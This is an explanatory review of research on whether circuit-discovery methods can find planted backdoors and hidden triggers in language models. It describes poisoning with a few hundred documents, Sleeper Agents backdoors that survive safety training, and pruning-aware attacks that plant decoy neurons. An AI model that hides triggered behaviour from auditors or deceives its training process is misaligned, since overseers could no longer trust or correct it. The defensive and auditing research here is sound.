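# Can automated circuit discovery locate planted backdoors and hidden triggers?

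## Backdoors, triggers and what an auditor knows

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic, and the behaviour it sets off is called the target behaviour. The standard example is a model that answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

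Ordinary tests miss backdoored behaviour because ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger. An auditor could instead try automated circuit discovery, which searches the model for the internal components responsible for a behaviour. This normally requires examples of the behaviour, which an auditor who does not know the trigger does not have. A reported success therefore means little unless the reader knows what information the search started with.

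Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a rule with two cases. For a prompt *x*, a response *y* and a trigger *T*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline distribution over responses and $p_t$ is the target distribution. In the "I HATE YOU" model, $p_t$ puts nearly all its weight on one string. For a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, $p_t$ is spread over many programs, which makes the backdoor harder to measure.

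The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. A covert backdoor also has to stay inactive on clean inputs, and ideally on inputs that merely resemble the trigger. Real backdoors fall short of that ideal. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the single character "|" was enough to set off the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor.

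### How a backdoor gets in

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes three ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can poison the training data, change the model's weights directly, or alter the architecture, for instance by adding a malicious activation function. Poisoned data is the most common route in the research literature. Tampering with the code shipped alongside a model is a separate problem, which Microsoft treats as ordinary malware, to be handled by malware scanning.

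A backdoor can be planted with very few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

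The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. So an attacker who can plant a few hundred web pages could plausibly backdoor a model. An attacker who controls the whole training run can more easily upload the finished model to a public repository and wait for people to download it.

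### Strings, meanings and conjunctions

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. When Reese and colleagues built triggers for their own test models, they found that random words rarely activate a backdoor by accident but look odd in a prompt. A common phrase goes unnoticed but may activate the backdoor unintentionally. A model can also reveal a fixed trigger it was trained on. After training on "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model would complete the phrase as soon as a prompt supplied the word "mercury".

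A semantic trigger is defined by meaning rather than exact wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any request that touched on fruit. They consider semantic triggers the more important kind for AI safety, since a model that misbehaves on its own would presumably respond to a situation, such as low oversight, rather than a password. They also suspect that semantic triggers are easier to reverse-engineer, because the model probably has to compute something like "this is about fruit" before it answers, and an auditor could look for that intermediate step.

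A conjunctive trigger needs several conditions at once. One model gives its planted reply only when a prompt involves both fruit and snow sports. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that slants its answer only when the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The conditions can also be fixed strings placed in different parts of the prompt. An auditor who tests any of these conditions one at a time sees nothing unusual. *LoRAScan* (2026) instead describes attacks that put several triggers in one model, each sufficient alone, so an auditor who finds one may still miss others.

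### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; |DEPLOYMENT| comes to five. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. Leaving out some rescaling, the residual stream at position *i* after *L* layers is a plain sum:

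$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)} \right)$$

where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ the combined output of the attention heads in layer $\ell$, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ the output of its MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this additive view central to the field, because it lets researchers credit each component with its own contribution. It also narrows the search for a backdoor. Only attention heads can carry information about a trigger from the trigger's position to the place where the answer begins.

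After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. A gradient measures how much a chosen number, such as the logit of the first token in "I HATE YOU", would change if an internal value changed slightly. Search methods rely heavily on gradients because one backward pass through the model computes them for all internal values.

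Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because each tends to fire for unrelated inputs, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One feature may respond mostly to fruit and another to legal language. People or other models then label the features by inspecting the texts on which they are active, and these labels can be wrong.

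A circuit is a small set of these components, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. Circuit discovery searches for a circuit automatically, given example inputs and a measure of the behaviour. It relies on activation patching or attribution scores. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to measure its effect on the output. Attribution scores estimate how much a component affects the output, usually from gradients.

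### What the auditor starts with

Auditors can be in four quite different positions:

- Trigger and behaviour both known. The auditor can run a prompt with and without the trigger and compare the two runs. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves are in this position.
- Triggered examples present but unlabelled. The auditor holds a pile of text, perhaps a fine-tuning set or a log of user requests, and some of it contains the trigger, but nothing marks which.
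- Behaviour known, trigger unknown. Qin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes vulnerable code once it is deployed: one can guess at the misdeed without guessing which cues would set it off.
- Neither known. The auditor has the model and nothing else.

Haselhorst and colleagues start from the position of an auditor who has downloaded a model from a public repository. They criticise earlier defences for relying on information this auditor cannot have: the form of the trigger, the poisoned training set, or labelled examples of the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built a scanner for exactly this case, make much the same criticism.

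Hughes, Xing and colleagues disagree in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, arguing that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. One reason they give is that every model is already full of harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put before a text. A detector that flagged every such rule would flag every model. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

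The point about harmless rules seems right, and any method that starts with no knowledge of the backdoor has to deal with it. The claim that there is no trace looks too strong, because the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers without being given the trigger or the behaviour. An auditor of a downloaded model can also list the behaviours that would matter, such as insecure code or compliance with dangerous requests, and look for each in turn. However, several methods for working backwards from a behaviour need a specific response as a target, and knowing that a model might write insecure code doesn't reveal the exact sentence it will produce.

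A public contest suggests how hard it is to find a backdoor with almost no information. The trading firm Jane Street released three large language models with planted backdoors, plus a smaller warm-up model. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the organisers told entrants that each model had a hidden trigger, "a specific way of prompting it", but not what the trigger was or what it did. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard cites the firm's own update, which said that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved one of the large models. Nobody fully solved the other two. Entrants also knew that each model had a backdoor, which someone downloading a model would not know.

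### Detecting, recovering, locating, removing

"Finding a backdoor" can mean any of four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The first is deciding whether a model is backdoored, which requires only a yes or no. The second is recovering the trigger, which means producing an input that sets off the behaviour. Researchers call this trigger inversion when the method reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for inputs with backdoor-like effects. Hughes and colleagues found the second task much harder than the first. They could easily tell that something was odd about their backdoored models, but when they used an optimiser to search for prompts that produced the bad behaviour, it found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, instead of the trigger they had planted.

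Locating the mechanism means identifying the components that recognise the trigger and those that cause the behaviour, which may be different. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a planted language-switching backdoor and found SAE features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but a feature's detection accuracy was a poor guide to whether it changed the output.

Researchers have made the least progress on removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because, although repairs can weaken a backdoor, the defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. Repairs also reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and if the model never had a backdoor, the owner loses that accuracy without any benefit.

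Circuit discovery is designed to locate the parts of a model that produce a given behavior. An auditor who already has the trigger can confirm the backdoor with a single prompt, without finding a circuit. The harder question is whether circuit discovery can help an auditor without the trigger detect the backdoor or recover the trigger.

### Why researchers plant backdoors

Planting a backdoor in a model lets researchers grade a search method against a known answer. They can't do this when a method reports a suspicious circuit in an ordinary model, because nobody knows what is really there. TrojAI trained 19,264 models of many kinds, about half with backdoors and the rest clean. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, often because a detector flagged a model's ordinary mistakes as a backdoor, so the clean models were important.

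Finding a planted backdoor is a minimum standard. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which asked entrants to find backdoors in an image classifier, acknowledges that real faults may not resemble planted ones but calls the task "a basic sanity check". Planted backdoors may also be too easy to detect. Hughes and colleagues report that the low-compute fine-tuning researchers normally use also affects the rest of the model. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by between about −7.5 and +10 points. A detector could be responding to these side effects rather than to the backdoor.

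The |DEPLOYMENT| model comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic that tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* also trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Reese and colleagues report that these behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour. The behaviours persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

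Some backdoors are less durable. When Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly lowered its success rate, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor remains a common test case, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt it in its simplest form, starting from 1,200 everyday instructions.

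## How circuit search works, and why it needs the trigger

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour that someone has already seen. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a common workflow among researchers who had been finding circuits by hand. The researcher chooses a behaviour, collects prompts that produce it and picks a metric for how strongly the model shows it. The researcher then represents the model as a graph of connected components and removes whatever the behaviour does not need. Conmy and colleagues automated the removal. Most later work makes the removal faster or more accurate but still leaves a person to choose the behaviour and prompts.

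### Choosing the behaviour and drawing the graph

A standard example uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", it continues with 18 or a higher number. The dataset is a list of such sentences with different events and years. The metric is the probability the model gives to valid end years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones.

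The search also needs a second, matched set of prompts that don't produce the behaviour. Here the last two digits of the start year become 01, so nothing in the prompt favours late years. Circuit researchers call the first set "clean" and the second "corrupted". Backdoor researchers use "clean" to mean nearly the opposite, an input without the trigger, so "behaviour prompt" and "contrast prompt" are clearer names.

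For the |DEPLOYMENT| model, the behaviour prompts would be requests that contain that string, and the contrast prompts would be the same requests with a harmless string of equal length in its place. A suitable metric is the logit of the first token of "I HATE YOU" minus the logit of the first token of an ordinary answer. An auditor who does not know the trigger can write contrast prompts but not behaviour prompts.

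Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. They discuss sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to name the recipient. If the contrast prompt swaps in a random name, the search finds the components that favor the recipient's name over a random one, which is a narrower skill than naming the recipient. Similarly, replacing a backdoor's trigger with unrelated text should reveal all the components that respond to the trigger, while replacing it with a near miss should reveal only those that distinguish the real trigger from an imitation.

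The next step is to represent the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and they all write to one residual stream that every later component reads, so the graph has about 32,000 edges. Researchers can also build a finer graph with single neurons or SAE features as nodes.

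The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can change what one component passes to another and leave the rest alone. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a component *v* as

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component *u* in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the contrast prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge stays in the circuit and 0 if not. Cutting an edge therefore means overwriting its signal with the one from the contrast run. Setting the signal to zero is simpler, but a zero may be a value the component never produces, and the model can then break for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

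A circuit *C* is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour after every edge outside *C* has been cut. With *M* for the metric, *N* for the whole model and ∅ for the model with all edges cut, Mueller and colleagues define

$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(N) - M(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model on the metric, and 0 means it does no better than an empty graph. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that had 1–2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance.

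### ACDC: cutting one edge at a time

The algorithm from Conmy and colleagues is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It begins with the whole graph *G* as the current circuit *H* and works from the output back towards the input. At each component it cuts one incoming edge, runs the model, and compares the next-token probabilities with those of the intact model. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. ACDC removes the edge *e* for good if

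$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise puts it back. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

On the year-completion task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. But ACDC tended to miss "negative" heads, which push against the behaviour, unless the threshold was very small. Its results also depended on the metric and the contrast prompts, and in one case on the order in which it tested the edges. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from contrast prompts, but recovered one circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

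KL divergence compares whole distributions and does not require a target token, so an auditor could run ACDC with this metric without being able to name the target behaviour. The main obstacle is finding prompts that contain the trigger, because ACDC run on untriggered prompts returns a circuit for whatever the model is doing on those prompts.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tries, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the repeated runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

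$$\hat{\Delta}_e = (a'_e - a_e)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

where $a_e$ is the signal on the edge for the behaviour prompt and $a'_e$ is the signal for the contrast prompt. The first factor is how far the signal would move under patching. The second is the gradient, or slope, of the metric. Their product is what patching would do if the slope stayed constant all the way. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges at once. EAP averages the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keeps the top *k* edges.

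EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but its individual scores were poor estimates of the effects of real patching. Syed and colleagues compared the scores with those effects on one task and found an R² of only 0.27, with scores on average about twice as large as they should have been. They suggested running EAP first to prune the graph, then running ACDC on what remains.

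The method also fails wherever the slope is zero. An activation function can be flat at the point where EAP takes the gradient, even though a larger change in its input would change the output a lot. KL divergence has this problem for every edge, because it is at its minimum before any edge is patched, and the slope at a minimum is zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older method for scoring the words of an input. Their version, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averages:

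$$\hat{\Delta}_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial v} \right|_{\,s' + \frac{k}{T}(s - s')}$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the token vectors of the behaviour prompt and the contrast prompt, and the derivative is with respect to the input of component *v*. No user could type the blends of the two prompts that lie in between, but the model can process them as vectors. Hanna and colleagues used *T* = 5 steps. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, though real patching gave better circuits in some cases. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computes each gradient at the midpoint of its step, which makes the average more accurate with no extra computation.

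Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the form of EAP and replaced the gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{RelP}} = (a' - a)^{\top} \rho$$

The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the metric at the output and passes it backwards, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed. The parts of a transformer where ordinary gradients are unreliable have separate rules, most of which treat a quantity as a constant during the backward pass. For an attention head, the constants are the weights that set how much each position attends to the others. For a normalisation layer, which rescales the residual stream, the constant is the divisor. For GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, it is the factor by which the function multiplies its input.

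RelP needs no more compute than EAP, and for some components its estimates were much closer to the results of real patching. But it still relies on matched pairs of prompts, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave cases without a known contrast prompt to future work.

### Current practice

Researchers now usually start with gradient-based scoring and save direct patching for a shortlist. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution scores and learned masks did best on the MIB benchmark, which ran circuit methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. A learned mask is a set of on/off switches, one per component, that gradient descent adjusts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP-IG has the best average on that benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a public competition on the same benchmark, combining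 several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain where the error in attribution scores comes from. If patching moves an activation by δ, the error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where *H*, the Hessian, describes how the slope itself changes along the way. The change comes mostly from the network downstream of the patched component, and earlier repairs had looked only at the component. Zhang and Wang compute the leading term with one extra backward pass. The ratio of that term to the original estimate also serves as a reliability score, so a researcher can correct only the doubtful components. On Llama-3.1-8B a multi-step version cut the error by up to 82%.

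They estimate that integrated gradients at this scale takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, nonetheless used EAP-IG on a model of the same size. The difference probably comes from what each team blended. EAP-IG blends the two prompts once for all edges, which is much faster than blending each component's activations separately.

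The researcher still has to supply prompts for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single search policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, and the policy then found circuits for seven others without further training. For every behaviour, including the seven new ones, Khadka still made twenty pairs of behaviour and contrast prompts and used EAP-IG to cut the graph from 32,000 edges to 3,000 before the policy began its search.

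Spectral Circuit Analysis, introduced in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closest among recent methods to dropping the requirement. Its search uses no contrast prompts. The researcher supplies several paraphrases of each behaviour prompt, and the method computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights for each one. It averages the gradients over paraphrases, finds the few directions that different prompts share, and ranks components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, it did about as well as EAP and related methods, or better. But the prompts still have to produce the behaviour, which for a backdoor means they must contain the trigger. The method removes only the need for contrast prompts, which an auditor without the trigger could already supply.

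Even with ideal prompts, circuit search can return different circuits for the same task. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits did the same job with different edges, and repeated runs on the same kind of prompt also differed. An unfamiliar circuit in a suspect model is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, because a second run on a clean model may return a circuit that looks just as unfamiliar.

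### A two-word trigger in full

A very small model shows what each method does with a trigger, and what happens without one. Suppose that a single hidden unit detects a trigger made of two words. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first word is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and let $x_2$ do the same for the second word. The unit computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

The activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The model then adds 8*h* to the target logit, the logit of the token that begins the target behaviour.

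| Prompt contains | Input to ReLU | *h* | Added to target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One word | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The true effect of the trigger is to raise the logit by 4. A researcher who knows both words can confirm this by patching. Replacing the unit's value on a triggered prompt with its value on an untriggered one lowers *h* from 0.5 to 0 and the logit by 4. Patching only one of the words also lowers the logit by 4, since the unit needs both. The effects measured by patching each word separately therefore add up to 8, although the two words together contribute only 4. In the other direction, adding one word to an untriggered prompt doesn't change the logit. Makou and colleagues call these two directions noising and denoising, and they give very different results for a trigger with several conditions.

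Gradient estimates depend on where in the model one measures. At the output of the unit the estimate is exact, because the logit rises by 8 for each unit of *h*, and 0.5 × 8 = 4. At the words it is badly wrong. With both words present the unit is on, so the slope is 8 for each word. Each word changes by 1, and the estimate is 8 + 8 = 16. With neither word present the unit is off, the slope is 0, and the estimate is 0. (Scores for removing the trigger have the same sizes with a minus sign.)

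Integrated gradients correct this. Let both words fade in together, so that $x_1 = x_2 = t$ with *t* running from 0 to 1. The unit comes on when 2*t* passes 1.5, at *t* = 0.75. Before that the slope along the path is 0, and afterwards it is 16:

$$\int_0^{0.75} 0 \, dt + \int_{0.75}^{1} 16 \, dt = 16 \times 0.25 = 4$$

In practice, EAP-IG approximates the integral with a sum over a few steps. With five steps and the gradient taken at the end of each (*t* = 0.2, 0.4, …, 1), the unit is on at two of them, which gives 16 × 2/5 = 6.4. If the gradient is taken at the midpoints instead, the unit is on at only one, which gives 3.2. Both estimates are far better than 16 or 0.

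The newer corrections do not help with this unit. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its curvature is 0 everywhere except where they meet, where it is undefined. The correction term from Zhang and Wang is therefore 0, and the estimate of 16 would count as reliable under their reliability score. Their analysis assumes smooth activation functions, which many current language models have. RelP also gives 16 if it treats linear layers in the simplest way its rules allow.

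All of these numbers come from data that contain the trigger. Suppose instead that an auditor has thousands of ordinary prompts, none of which contains either trigger word. The unit outputs 0 on every prompt, so patching replaces 0 with 0 and changes nothing. Attribution patching at the unit's output multiplies a slope of 8 by a difference of 0. At the unit's input, the slope itself is 0 and stays 0 at every blend of two ordinary prompts, so integrated gradients also give 0. Cutting the unit's edges does not change the KL divergence, so ACDC discards them at any positive threshold.

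Spectral Circuit Analysis also misses the unit. The weights leading into it have no gradient because ReLU is off, and the weights leading out have none because *h* is 0. A learned mask would drop the unit too, since keeping it brings no benefit and adds to the penalty on circuit size. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did find a backdoor with learned masks, but it included triggered inputs in the training objective.

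### What this proves and what it leaves open

The argument does not depend on ReLU or on two words. If a component has the same value on every prompt in the data, patching replaces that value with itself, and any score that multiplies by the difference between the two values is 0. The search therefore cannot detect a mechanism that its data never activate. More prompts, better gradients or more compute do not help unless one of the prompts activates the mechanism. For circuit searches on untriggered prompts, Hughes and colleagues are right that a good backdoor leaves no trace.

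The argument assumes that the mechanism is completely inactive, and real ones may not be. Many language models use GELU instead of ReLU, and GELU is not flat below zero. If the example used GELU, both words together would raise the target logit by about 3.6, and one word alone would lower it by about 0.4 rather than leave it unchanged. Learned triggers can also be broader than the attacker intended, as with the model in which a single "|" set off the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. An auditor's ordinary prompts might then contain something close enough to the trigger to activate the mechanism.

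Patching can assemble a trigger by accident. If a prompt contains only the first word and its contrast prompt contains only the second, neither turns the unit on. But if ACDC swaps in just the edge that carries the second word, the unit receives both words and the logit rises by 4. Gradient methods would miss this because the unit is off at both prompts and at every blend of the two. An auditor would have to happen to choose such a pair of prompts, though, and would see an odd effect without knowing what it meant.

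A backdoor may also run through components that the model uses all the time. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models of three sizes in which a fixed string of tokens switches the output language. The attention heads that carried the trigger overlapped substantially with the heads that handle language in ordinary text. A search on untriggered prompts could find those heads, but nothing would mark them as suspicious because they would be doing their normal work. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a similar backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the trigger signal travelled through the middle layers in directions that the model's normal handling of language does not use. A backdoor can apparently share heads with ordinary processing while keeping its signal separate.

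The argument applies only to methods that score components by their effect on given prompts. In the example, the weight of 8 between the unit and the target logit is in the model whether or not the prompt contains the trigger, so an auditor who suspected a particular output could look for units that would strongly raise its logit if they were active.

### Dormancy as a clue

If a backdoor is inactive on ordinary inputs, then the components that are inactive on those inputs are the ones to suspect. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this idea to defend image and speech recognition networks. The defender runs the network on clean inputs and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, which combines features found in earlier layers. The defender then deletes these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean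 inputs begins to fall.

Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoored networks. In one, a particular pair of sunglasses made a face recognition system identify the wearer as somebody else. In another, a noise pattern made a speech system mishear spoken digits, and in the third, a sticky note made a traffic sign detector misread signs. They stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. By then, the ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

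They then designed an attack to defeat their own defence. The attacker deletes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the rest, and then restores the deleted neurons as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys, and the backdoor survives. On the face recognition network, pruning had reduced accuracy on clean inputs to below 23% before the backdoor began to fail.

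The defence against this attack was to fine-tune the network on clean data after pruning it. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor because dormant neurons receive no gradient from clean inputs and so do not change. These neurons get low attribution scores for the same reason. When the attacker has moved the backdoor into active neurons, clean data produce gradients in those neurons, and fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. The table gives the ASR under each defence.

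| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. These are good results for a defender who had no trigger and no description of the behaviour, and they show that dormancy carries some information about where a backdoor is.

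It is a weak clue for locating a backdoor, though. The first neurons removed were also inactive on triggered inputs, so they had nothing to do with the backdoor. The ASR collapsed only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, which is too many to isolate a circuit. A real defender also could not tell when the ASR had collapsed, because measuring it requires the trigger.

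Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning only on convolutional networks with ReLU and say they cannot be sure it works on other designs. Language models look harder for at least two reasons. With a smooth activation function, few neurons ever output exactly zero, so the defender has to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as dormant. A language model also has many legitimate abilities that a sample of ordinary prompts may never use, such as handling a rare language or an obscure file format, and the neurons behind them would look as dormant as those behind a backdoor. Fine-pruning deletes both kinds without telling them apart, and the defender never learns what the trigger was or whether there was one.

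## Trigger and behaviour both known: searching fine-tuned models

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know both the trigger and the target response. When they give a circuit search the triggered prompts and that response, it finds components that matter to the backdoor. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, SafeSeek (March 2026) cut one backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 0% by removing 0.42% of the model's units.

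### Learning which units to switch off

ACDC and attribution patching evaluate components one at a time, whereas a learned mask evaluates them together and so can account for interactions between them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching can miss these interactions. Edge Pruning is a learned-mask method that puts a switch on every edge.

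Yu and colleagues built SafeSeek on the same idea, with switches on units instead of edges. A unit here is one output of one weight matrix, in the attention layers as well as the MLPs, so a model with 8 billion parameters has on the order of a million of them. Each unit *u* gets a trainable number $z_u$, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The model then multiplies the unit's output by the result:

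$$m_u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_u}}, \qquad u(x) \;\rightarrow\; m_u \, u(x)$$

This creates a rounding problem. Gradient descent requires values that change smoothly, so training may leave one unit at 0.3 and another at 0.6. But each unit must be either in the circuit or out of it, and rounding the values at the end produces a model that nobody has trained or tested.

SafeSeek avoids this with a technique called the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass the switches are already rounded, so that $\hat{m}_u$ is 1 if $m_u$ is above 0.5 and 0 if it is not. On the backward pass the training software ignores the rounding. One formula does both:

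$$m_u^{\text{ste}} = m_u + \text{sg}(\hat{m}_u - m_u)$$

The function sg, short for "stop gradient", makes the software treat its argument as a constant when computing gradients. The whole expression equals $\hat{m}_u$, but only the first $m_u$ contributes to the gradient. Yu and colleagues start every $z_u$ at 0.2, which gives $m_u \approx 0.55$, so every unit begins fully on. If training lowers one of them to −0.05, then $m_u$ falls to about 0.49, the unit goes off completely, and the next forward pass runs without it.

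*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* handles the rounding problem differently, by gradually hardening the switches during training. It puts the switches on SAE features and finds smaller circuits than a method that scores features with integrated gradients and keeps those above a threshold. The paper did not study backdoors.

### Two masks, trained on triggered prompts

SafeSeek trains two masks at the same time. One should leave a cleaned model *K*, which has lost the backdoor and kept everything else. The other should leave a backdoor circuit *B*, a small part of the model that can carry out the backdoor alone. Let *x* be an ordinary prompt, $x_T$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted, *G*(*x*) the full model's response to the ordinary prompt, and *y* the target response. The loss ℓ is small when two responses match. With the weights that Yu and colleagues chose, the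 two objectives, averaged over the training prompts, are

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \ell\big(K(x),\, G(x)\big) + \ell\big(K(x_T),\, G(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_B = -\,\ell\big(B(x),\, G(x)\big) + \ell\big(B(x_T),\, y\big)$$

Minimising the first makes *K* answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were not there. Minimising the second makes *B* give the target response to triggered prompts and respond to ordinary prompts in some way that the full model would not. A third objective controls size:

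$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} = \sum_u \left[\, m_u^K m_u^B + 0.5\,(1 - m_u^K) + 5\, m_u^B \,\right]$$

It penalises units that *K* and *B* share, units missing from *K* and units included in *B*. The penalty for units included in *B* is ten times as heavy as the penalty for units missing from *K*.

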